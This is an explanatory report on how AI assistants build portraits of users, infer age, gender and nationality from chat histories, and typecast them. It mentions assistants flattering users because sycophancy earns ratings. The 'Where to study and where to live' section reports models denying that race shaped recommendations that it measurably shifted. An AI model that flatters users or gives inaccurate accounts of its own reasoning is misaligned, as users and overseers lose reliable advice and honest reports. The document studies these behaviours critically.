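Explicit choices have their own problem, because people reward flattery. The grading model scored the answers for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, on a ten-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, after adjusting for length and other traits. Specific, detailed answers gained more, at 4.9 points, but a summariser that looks for patterns in someone's choices could still describe the person as liking agreement. An assistant that followed such a portrait might tell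 Robin that every plan for the fundraiser was excellent, and get good ratings for it.

### Can a model stand in for the person?

Testing portraits on real people is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the user instead. This also tests the description the model is given, because if it captures what someone wants, the model should be able to predict that person's judgements.

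Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics, their account of their values and their statement of how an AI should behave. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, it first held its own conversations with them. The researchers compared its rankings with the participant's using Kendall's τ:

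τ = (C − D) / 6

Four assistants form six pairs. C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0.

| Comparison with the participant's ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
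| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The last row is a realistic ceiling because people don't rate and rank with perfect consistency. A τ of 0.22 means GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with 78% for the participant's own ratings.

The simulation closely matched the preferences of the group as a whole. Its average preference for each assistant correlated with the human average at 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four assistants. A developer could use simulated users to find out which assistant is most popular and still learn very little about which one suits a particular user.

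Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which it saw the assistants. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first assistant best 45% of the time and the last only 7%. People's choices were more even, between 23% and 29% for each position. Because the researchers shuffled the order, GPT-4o's bias largely cancelled out across the group, but it could still make the prediction for any one person wrong.

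The simulated users also behaved like caricatures. They repeated details from their profiles, praised the assistant and wrote in polished prose, whereas the real participants were often terse and informal. When asked for a controversial topic, they tended to choose safe debates such as universal basic income, and only real people brought up subjects such as abortion or Israel and Palestine. The simulated users were also much more alike than the people they represented, especially when talking about their emotions.

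Newer simulators may do better, but Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem when they used models as judges. They gave four models the same material the participants saw, plus six examples, and asked them to predict which outputs the participants would dislike. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

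Judge models can also make personalisation look more valuable than it is. A judge model given a simulated researcher's papers preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, but the five real users in the earlier trial liked about 60% of each kind. All five did prefer the finished personalised reports to ordinary ones, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small. Despite these limits, tests with real people are rare. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a major language-processing conference, and found only two that ran studies with real end users.

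### Preferences the user hasn't mentioned

Some preferences appear nowhere in the history, so even a perfect summariser would miss them, but an assistant can still ask about them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. GPT-4o played a user with up to three hidden preferences who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The assistant could ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and had to produce an answer or a summary that respected every preference. The tests also included 20 Questions, with a hidden object in place of a preference.

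In one example, a traveller who avoids spicy food asked for restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then about formal or casual dining, and found the restriction with its third question, which was about diet. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and needed five questions to find it.

Success rates across the benchmark ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and how many preferences were hidden. Hiding more generally made the task harder. The scoring is generous because the assistant writes a new answer after every question and succeeds as soon as one satisfies the judge, which was also GPT-4o. A real traveller might get only one list of restaurants. Real people may also not know their preferences well enough to answer the questions. However, all four assistants tested were small or old by current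 standards, so newer models may ask better questions.

Answering questions also takes the user's time. In a survey by Balepur and colleagues, researchers disliked having to explain their needs again for every report, and one interviewee wanted the system to "know about me once then act accordingly". A portrait could save the traveller from repeating the restriction, but only after an assistant had asked about it or the traveller had brought it up.

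### Which methods people find acceptable

Kirk and colleagues finished their experiment by asking participants about six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its answers. For each source, participants rated how useful it would be, how far it would leave them in control and how comfortable they would feel. The average scores, out of 100, were roughly:

| What the AI would learn from | Acceptability |
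|---|---|
| Instructions the person wrote | 76 |
| The person's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| The person's full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, recorded by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the person deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74 and passive ones 53. The participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem like a more natural method.

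Participants were not asked about written portraits, but they were asked about chat histories, which chatbot companies rely on heavily to write them. They gave chat histories 71 for usefulness and only 58 for control. They rated psychological characteristics lower still, and a summariser can easily infer these from chat histories. Someone who is content for an assistant to remember a conversation about a difficult week at work may not want it to infer that they are anxious.

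## How age, gender and nationality are guessed from ordinary messages

People seldom tell a chatbot their age or gender outright. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to search 1.24 million messages to ChatGPT for personal information. The model flagged 34.5% of them, under a generous rule that assumed users were asking about themselves. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender, while a quarter were about work or education. But a model can often guess unstated traits from the other things a user writes, which is called attribute inference.

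### What gives a trait away

Sometimes people reveal where they live through their wording, without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 identified the city as Melbourne, which is known for this way of turning across traffic.

Details about someone's life can reveal their age through simple arithmetic. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) treats a bachelor's degree plus seven years' experience as a sign that someone is in their thirties, though a person who graduated at 22 would be 29. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), the price of karak (a spiced tea), and watching the 2010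 Asian Games after school. The local details point to Doha, and the memory of the Games points to an age of about 28 to 33. That range assumes the writer was between 12 and 17 in 2010, but a six-year-old could also have watched the Games after school and would now be 22.

Topics are usually weaker clues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that in the PRISM conversations, younger people were more likely to discuss looking for a job, and people in Europe and the Americas were more likely to discuss pets. But many 50-year-olds also look for jobs. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* therefore labels an inference "stereotype" if it is based on what seems typical of a group, such as a taste for calligraphy, rather than on the person's circumstances, such as a degree.

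A language model can combine many small clues to guess a person's age or sex. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to guess these traits for 208 Reddit users from an average of 450 comments each, and had it cite the comments it based each guess on. The cited comments typically made up about 3% of a person's history. A model that read only those comments got the trait right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. Weak evidence can also look convincing. Human checkers, who didn't know which comments GPT-4o had cited, judged that random ones supported the guess a third of the time.

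### A worked example with a thousand people

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of them men and half women, and that men are more likely to ask it technical questions:

| | Ask technical questions | Don't ask them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Women | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A model that assumes everyone who asks technical questions is a man is right about 350 of the 550 people who ask them, or 64%. It is wrong about 200 of the 500 women, or 40%, even though the assumption rests on a real and fairly large difference between men and women.

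Precision is the share of a model's guesses of "man" that are right, here 64%. Recall is the share of a group that the model correctly identifies. If the model guesses "woman" for everyone who doesn't ask technical questions, recall is 70% for men (350 of 500) and 60% for women (300 of 500).

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a high score for women by calling everyone a woman. With a precision of 300/450 = 0.67 and a recall of 0.60, the F1 is 0.63 for women, compared with 0.67 for men. Researchers often report a weighted F1, an average in which larger groups count for more, and here it is 0.65.

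The example also shows how weak clues can add up. Before reading anything, the odds that a user is a man are 1 to 1. A technical question changes them to

1 × (0.70 / 0.40) = 1.75

or 1.75 to 1, which is the same as 64%. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 75%, and a third to 84%. But clues from one person are often related. Someone who asks about Linux probably also asks about programming, and a model that counts these as separate evidence will become too confident.

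The accuracy of the guess also depends on the mix of users. If 800 of the 1,000 were men and the habits of each group stayed the same, 560 men and 80 women would ask technical questions. Guessing that anyone who asks a technical question is a man would then be right 87.5% of the time, but it would still be wrong about 40% of the women.

### Early demonstrations

Staab and colleagues brought this ability to wide attention in 2023. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. After a commercial anonymising tool blanked out places, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The researchers had set the correct answers by reading the comments, so if a comment misled both them and GPT-4, the wrong guess counted as correct.

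*Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on dating profiles, whose authors had stated their own traits. From about 300 words of text, the model got gender right 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Leaving out profiles with words that gave away the author's gender barely changed this result. The model was 66% accurate at telling people over 30 from younger ones, compared with 53% by chance. But people write dating profiles to describe themselves, which they rarely set out to do when asking a chatbot for help.

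### Complete ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella's main experiment tested the guesses on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, gender and country. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, first removed messages in which users identified themselves, such as ones beginning "As a single mother". Companies and researchers often share chat logs after similar cleaning.

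The same model then read the first 5% of each person's remaining messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to the full history. At each step it explained its reasoning in two or three sentences and guessed the person's age bracket, gender and country. It could name any country, but for gender it had to choose "male" or "female", with no option to abstain.

The table gives weighted F1 scores. For comparison, it includes a rule that always picks the most common answer, and a conventional classifier trained on the words, style and topics of the full histories.

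| Trait | Commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama, first 5% | Llama, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

For country and gender, the first 5% of the history provided at least 70% of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. Deleting recent chats may therefore do little to hide either trait. Age was much harder to guess, and even with the full history, Llama barely beat the conventional classifier.

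Zaman and Garimella also report that Llama typically settled on the correct gender or country after reading 5% of the history, the smallest amount they tested. This figure covers only people whose gender or country the model eventually guessed correctly. It also overstates how quickly the model identifies men, because a model that starts by assuming everyone is a man is immediately right about every man.

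The high score for country should also be interpreted cautiously. Writing in Portuguese is almost enough to identify the Brazilian users, and the text still contained local slang and currencies. According to the study's introduction, the researchers removed names of people and places, but the methods section describes name detection only as part of a separate audit, and only for English messages. If some place names remained, the result would be weaker evidence of subtle inference than it seems, but it would still show that removing self-descriptions doesn't hide where someone lives.

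### Whom the model gets wrong

The overall scores hide large differences between groups:

| Group | People | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
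| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama misidentified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and gave no usable answer for a few others. It misidentified only 8% of the men as women. Overall, it got 76% of genders right, but always guessing "man" would have got 66% right.

Giving Llama more text did little to correct its errors about women. It identified 46% of them from a quarter of their message history and 50% from all of it. For Brazilians, accuracy fell from 94% to 81% with the extra text, perhaps because their later messages contained more English.

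Llama also misplaced 47% of the Pakistanis and 25% of the Nigerians, about 140 people in total. It guessed the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in the whole study, so it cannot have classified all of these people as Americans or Britons, although Zaman and Garimella say in their discussion that it did. It also wrongly placed roughly 60 people in India, probably including many Pakistanis. Still, 91% of its guesses outside the study's four countries were the United States or the United Kingdom.

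None of the 59 people aged 45 or over ended up in the right bracket.

### Four assumptions

To find out where the errors came from, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations. Four assumptions kept recurring:

- Technical topics, such as Linux or finance, mean a man.
- Advanced technical skill means someone in the West.
- Fluent English without local words or currencies means an American.
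- Modern software or informal language means a young person.

Llama put people over 45 into younger brackets, and its explanations mentioned that they discussed 3D modelling software. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, so the explanations alone are weak evidence. But the errors affect the groups that the assumptions in these explanations would misclassify: women, English-speaking Nigerians and Pakistanis, and older people who use new software.

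The assumption about men has little support among ChatGPT users recruited in the same way. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) sorted the conversations of 1,252 people from the same four countries by topic. In Brazil, technical topics made up a larger share of men's conversations than of women's, by an estimated 3 to 11 percentage points. This was the only gender difference in topics, in any country, that remained statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

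The assumption about age has a better basis in at least one country. In Pakistan, the share of conversations about programming and technology was 10 to 29 percentage points higher among people aged 18 to 25 than among those over 35. But a difference between groups doesn't justify assuming that every user of modern software is young.

Models sometimes guess these traits without any evidence from the user. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clues about who was asking, and told them to infer traits such as gender, race and education. The right response was to say that they couldn't determine the trait. GPT-4.1 mini guessed a gender for nearly all the questions, choosing "male" 157 times and "female" 53 times. Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the ChatGPT study, chose "male" 105 times and "female" 64 times.

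In one example, a model inferred that a wealthy, well-educated white woman from a city had asked, "What should I know before going on a cruise?" It chose "female" because it associated women with planning holidays in advance. Across the models, technical or analytical language suggested a man, while care, empathy and household planning suggested a woman. The models often gave no real reason for choosing "male", as if that were the default.

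### Search and video histories

ChatGPT is not the only service whose records give these traits away. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, 212 of the Indian participants also donated their Google searches, their YouTube searches and the list of YouTube videos they had watched. Llama made the same kind of guesses from each source, and the researchers added religion, education, income and voting preference. These are the weighted F1 scores:

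| Source | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while searches did better for the other three traits. With only 212 people, the small differences may be due to chance.

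A search can make a trait such as religion fairly easy to guess, for example when someone searches YouTube for how to perform a Muslim prayer. The researchers describe removing self-identifying messages only from the ChatGPT histories, so the comparison may favour the search records. But a short search gives little sign of why the person made it. High earners often look up ordinary things, such as directions or help with a child's schoolwork, and Llama tended to place them in a middle income bracket.

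The gender scores are much higher than the 0.76 in the main experiment, but 174 of these 212 people were men, so always guessing "man" would have given a weighted F1 of 0.74. From the ChatGPT histories, Llama correctly identified only 53% of the women, hardly more than before. It did best with Google searches, at 61%, but still misclassified women who searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certificates. Llama failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

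### Would other models do the same?

The exact scores come from one model, which Meta released in late 2024 and the researchers ran in a compressed version. In a trial on 100 samples per trait, it beat three smaller open-weight models on all three traits. The smallest got 62% of genders right, compared with the larger model's 76%. Newer and larger models may do better, but they may also refuse to guess. In the test by Panda and colleagues, GPT-5 almost always answered that it couldn't tell. That is a sensible response to a question about cruises, but it doesn't show what GPT-5 could infer from a year of chats.

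The amount of text also matters. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6, a recent Chinese model, single PRISM conversations and asked it to guess seven traits of the user. It did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender (a score of 58.6, against 49.8) and English proficiency, and did slightly worse for age. Like Llama, it guessed "male" and "18–34" too often. This is compatible with the quick results from ChatGPT histories, because 5% of a history can still be a lot of text, such as 50 messages for someone who has sent 1,000.

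The participants in the ChatGPT study did paid online tasks and were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Their records listed only two genders. In a group with more older people or fewer English speakers, the same four assumptions would produce different errors.

ChatGPT already estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. The signals include how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use it and what age they gave. Adults wrongly treated as teenagers get an email and can prove their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Users may get no such notice when a language model's portrait of them contains a wrong guess.

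### From a guess to a line in a portrait

In the thousand-person example, a careful model would assign a 64% probability that someone who asks technical questions is a man. A summariser using the same clue might write "He is a software developer who prefers detailed answers", leaving out the probability. If it did this for all 550 people who ask technical questions, 200 of the portraits would describe a woman as a man, and nothing in the text would distinguish them from the other 350.

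A summariser can assign a user a gender just by choosing a pronoun, even in a sentence about something else. Robin's portrait includes the line "She runs for exercise", although Robin never mentioned a gender. A reader verifying that line would probably check only whether Robin runs. An assistant given the portrait may then tailor its answers to a woman.

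## How a guessed trait changes what the assistant says

Suppose Robin asks an assistant for a running plan, and Robin's portrait says "She is a mother in her thirties". The assistant suggests 20-minute sessions that fit around childcare. This can go wrong in two ways. If Robin has no children, the summariser has put Robin in the wrong group, which is misclassification. If Robin is a mother in her thirties but wants to train for a marathon, the group is right, but the assistant has based the plan on a stereotype of what mothers want, which is typecasting.

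The model in Zaman and Garimella's study misclassified almost half the women as men. Better guessing would fix that error, but it can't fix typecasting, because people in the same group want different things.

In the earlier example of a thousand chatbot users, 350 of the 500 men and 200 of the 500 women asked technical questions. Suppose those 550 people would also like a technical explanation of a medical test result, and the other 450 would like a plain one. An assistant that goes by gender gives men the technical version and women the plain one, so 150 men and 200 women get the version they don't want.

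| What the assistant goes by | People who get the wrong version |
|---|---|
| Nothing (technical for everyone) | 450 |
| Gender, guessed correctly 80% of the time | 410 |
| Gender, always correct | 350 |
| Each person's own preference | 0 |

(The second row assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to what people prefer.) Knowing everyone's gender helps, but still leaves 150 men and 200 women with the wrong version. Only information about the individuals can reduce those numbers.

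### Planting clues in a conversation

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how a model's picture of the user changes during a chat. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control every clue about the user. The simulated user opens with either a neutral greeting or a statement of age, gender, race or socio-economic status, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old". The user then makes six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits.

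In some conversations, the requests mention neutral things, such as bread or water. In others, they all mention things that people stereotypically associate with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. In a third set, the stereotypes conflict with what the user has said, as when a man asks about clothing design.

The researchers tested three small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and measured each model's picture of the user in three ways:

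- **Probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on the opening greetings, where they knew the right answer, and then applied them later in the chat. A probe could also answer "no information".
- **Surprisal.** They inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" and checked which group the model found least surprising as the next word. The surprisal of a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it.
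- **Answers.** They asked direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

When users had said nothing about themselves, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions. But after stereotypically Asian requests, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. Llama's figure rose from 0% to 24.6%. When asked for the festival story, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So a user who asks "What do you think my race is?" may get a refusal and still get other answers that depend on a guess about race.

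Stating an identity weakened the effect but didn't always stop it. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74% of the time) than the group the user had stated (24% to 39%). Llama was more stable, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender for some users up to 38.6% of the time. The wrong gender also appeared in Gemma's answers to indirect questions, 8% to 26% more of which mentioned the stereotyped gender.

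These tests are more extreme than ordinary use, since few real users send six stereotyped requests in a row. The models are also small and now old. A probe shows only that information is present inside a model, and that information may not affect a given answer. Gemma's probe became more erratic during neutral chats too, so its exact percentages may be unreliable.

### A correction that needs the user's help

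Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the model's picture of the user with a method called steering. They multiplied the probe's weights for the right group by a chosen factor and added the result to the model's internal numbers. This worked well when the user had stated an identity. At the end of the conversation, the stated group was the least surprising one in more than 77% of chats, and in all chats for many groups. When the factor was too large, the answers broke down until they contained only the name of the group.

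When the user hadn't stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information". This generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

The successful version also made the models mention the user's stated group more often. This corrects misclassification but could encourage typecasting. For example, a man who asks about clothing design may want only design advice, without a reminder that he is a man.

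### Where to study and where to live

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, measured how clues about a user's race change the advice models give. They sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for either suitable American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. The requests varied in details such as budgets and test scores. Some also contained a clue to the user's race: a feature of dialect, a mention of something associated with a racial group, or an outright statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black".

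The researchers looked up each recommended place in official statistics and calculated

mean share = average over places of (people of the user's race there / all people there)

Outright statements changed the recommendations most. Mentions of associated things, such as volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. These are the mean Black shares of the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users:

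| Model | No clue to race | Clue given, model denied using it | Clue given, model admitted using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

Recommendations shifted much more when a model admitted using a trait, so the admissions are informative. They still moved by 3 to 7 percentage points when it denied doing so, which makes the denials unreliable. Not every denial was wrong. For GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users, the share was 11.18% when the model denied using race and 11.17% when there was no clue to the user's race.

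A higher share isn't automatically worse, because someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants it to affect the answer and may be pleased to hear about historically Black colleges. But a user who mentions a volunteering job hasn't asked for this and might not be Black.

Typecasting is easiest to see in how narrow some recommendations were. Llama 3.1 70B had the user's race right when users stated that they were Black, but the neighbourhoods it recommended to them contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. The neighbourhoods Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

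The models also gave different reasons for their recommendations. Even when requests differed only in dialect and expressed the same worry about cost, the models emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic students and part-time work more for Black students. All seven models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

### Correct profiles, average answers

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed misclassification by giving models true profiles. They had seven models predict how 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, had each answered 55 questions. The models received either no information, a profile with six facts (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), or an invented conversation about careers or investments.

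The researchers measured two things. One was the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, where 1 is a perfect match. The other was how often the model pulled people towards their group. This happens when

‖m − g‖ < ‖h − g‖

where h is the person's set of answers, m is the model's, g is the median answer of the person's group to each question, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of answers. If the model's answers are replaced by those of another random member of the group, the condition holds about 50% of the time.

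| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, conversation | Pulled to group, profile | Pulled to group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
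| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

(The conversation columns average the two topics.) Profiles improved the match for five of the seven models, and those five also pulled more than half of people towards their group. To test whether this was chance, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For the same five models, the pull was stronger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for all six facts.

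Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping. This describes the answers fairly, but some pull towards the group is unavoidable. If a model knows only six facts about someone, the group's median answer is a sensible guess, yet a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on this measure. The best evidence against this objection is Qwen2.5-7B, which pulled 69% of people towards their group even though the profile made its answers less accurate. For the other models, the mistake would be to treat a reasonable guess about a group as knowledge of one person.

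Conversations reduced the pull towards the group's average for every model, and the researchers recommend that assistants accumulate a person's history rather than demographic labels. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because reducing the pull only helps if the answers move towards the person's own views. With conversations, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched people slightly worse than with no information. GPT-5 had written the conversations from the demographic profiles, so they contained no real evidence of what each person believed.

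The researchers also tested four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of them again moved away from the group average. That test didn't measure whether the models got closer to the users' own values.

In a small extra experiment more directly about portraits, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile plus a simulated memory of the person's values, such as "this user strongly values family", based on that person's real survey answers. The share of people pulled towards their group rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Even true statements about a person may lead a model to assume other traits that usually go with them. They tested only one model and kept the profile in the prompt, so the result is only a warning sign.

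### When the portrait should make no difference

Some questions have the same answer whoever asks them. For example, a user might ask what Kevin is most likely to feel when, after a few years in his job, he unexpectedly hears that he will be promoted. The expected answer is joy, whatever the user's income.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models questions from an established test of emotional understanding. They left out nine of the test's 42 questions because human reviewers thought the answer might reasonably vary between people. They wrote 30 pairs of user profiles and placed them in the system prompt. In each pair, one version of the user was wealthy and well connected, and the other faced economic or social barriers.

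Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right with no profile, 80.1% with an advantaged profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 got 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6% in the same conditions. Six models did significantly better with advantaged profiles than with disadvantaged ones, while one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better with disadvantaged ones.

With 33 questions left, each is worth 3 points, so the gap between rich and poor users is about one question for Claude and less than two for DeepSeek-R1. Having any profile at all hurt Claude's score more than the difference between rich and poor profiles did. The researchers read several models' reasoning on questions the models got wrong, and found that most had worked the user's details into an answer about somebody else.

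The effect also appeared when the simulated user described their own problem and asked for advice. According to expert rankings, Claude 3.7 chose worse responses for women and non-binary people than for men, while a version of Qwen3 4B chose better ones. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, developers would have to test each one.

Fang and colleagues also trained two very small models on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant profiles. The advantage for wealthy users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in one model and from 5.5 to −2.3 in the other, so the second model slightly favoured disadvantaged users. Both became somewhat worse at following instructions.

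A portrait can also contain an unnecessary group label. While checking profiles written by their AI research assistant, Balepur and colleagues found that one, for a simulated user in their benchmark, described awkward phrasing in the user's papers as "suggesting a potential non-native English writing background". The guess could be wrong, since a co-author may have written the awkward sentences. Even if it is right, it could lead the assistant to simplify its English for someone who reads technical papers with ease. The observation that some phrasing is awkward is enough for the assistant to help with it.

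### Prejudice that builds up in memory

A memory can also absorb the user's own prejudices about other people. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated 100 turns of ordinary questions and reworded up to 30% of them to include a biased remark, such as a complaint that an older colleague was too set in his ways to learn new software. Every 20 turns, they had the assistant score people in invented scenarios, for example by predicting a salary, changing only details such as age or race. They measured unfairness as the spread of the average scores between groups:

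spread = √[(1/K) × Σ (sₖ − s̄)²]

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the average score for group k and s̄ is the average across groups.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and a memory system called Mem0, the spread grew by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to two groups starting with equal scores and ending about 11 points apart. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Unfairness also increased in about 70% of combinations where the remarks and the decision concerned different traits. Random drift alone would produce increases in about half, so the spillover between traits is weaker than it first appears.

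In one remedy, a second model checked each retrieved memory and attached a warning to any that seemed biased. The growth fell from 5.65 to 2.55 points when the checker was a capable model, but rose to 6.25 when it was a small one.

This is only indirect evidence about portraits of users, because the researchers planted the bias on purpose and the unfair scores went to people other than the user. But an assistant that remembers Robin's complaints about an older colleague could later give Robin unfair advice about whom to hire.

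### When group information helps

The thousand-person example also supports using group information. When nothing else was known about the people, knowing their gender reduced the number of wrong versions from 450 to 350. Llama 3.1 70B's match with real people's values nearly doubled when Zhong and colleagues gave it six demographic facts.

Leaving identity out does not make an assistant neutral either. Kantharuban and colleagues found that white users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the models' default answers already resembled those for white users. Users of other races had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them equally well. If an assistant ignored that information, they would not get the suitable recommendations that white users get by default.

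The case against tailoring recommendations to a guessed trait depends on what is at stake. A poor restaurant suggestion spoils one evening, but a student who never hears about a suitable university has no way of noticing the omission. Housing in American cities has a long history of racial exclusion, and Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't assume that race determines where someone wants to live.

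Group information should also matter less as an assistant learns about the person. In the example, 70% of men and 40% of women want technical explanations. Suppose a user asks a follow-up question that people who want technical explanations are four times as likely to ask as people who don't. For a woman, this multiplies the odds of 0.4/0.6 by four, raising the probability that she wants technical explanations from 40% to 73%. For a man, the probability rises from 70% to 90%. After two such questions, assuming they are independent, the probabilities are 91% and 97%, so the gap between women and men has shrunk from 30 points to 6. An assistant that still treats the two very differently at that point is typecasting them.

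### Telling tailoring from stereotyping

The easiest test is to change the user's identity, keep the request the same and compare the answers. Any difference in the answers about Kevin's promotion is an error, but a difference in university recommendations is harder to judge because the user may have wanted it.

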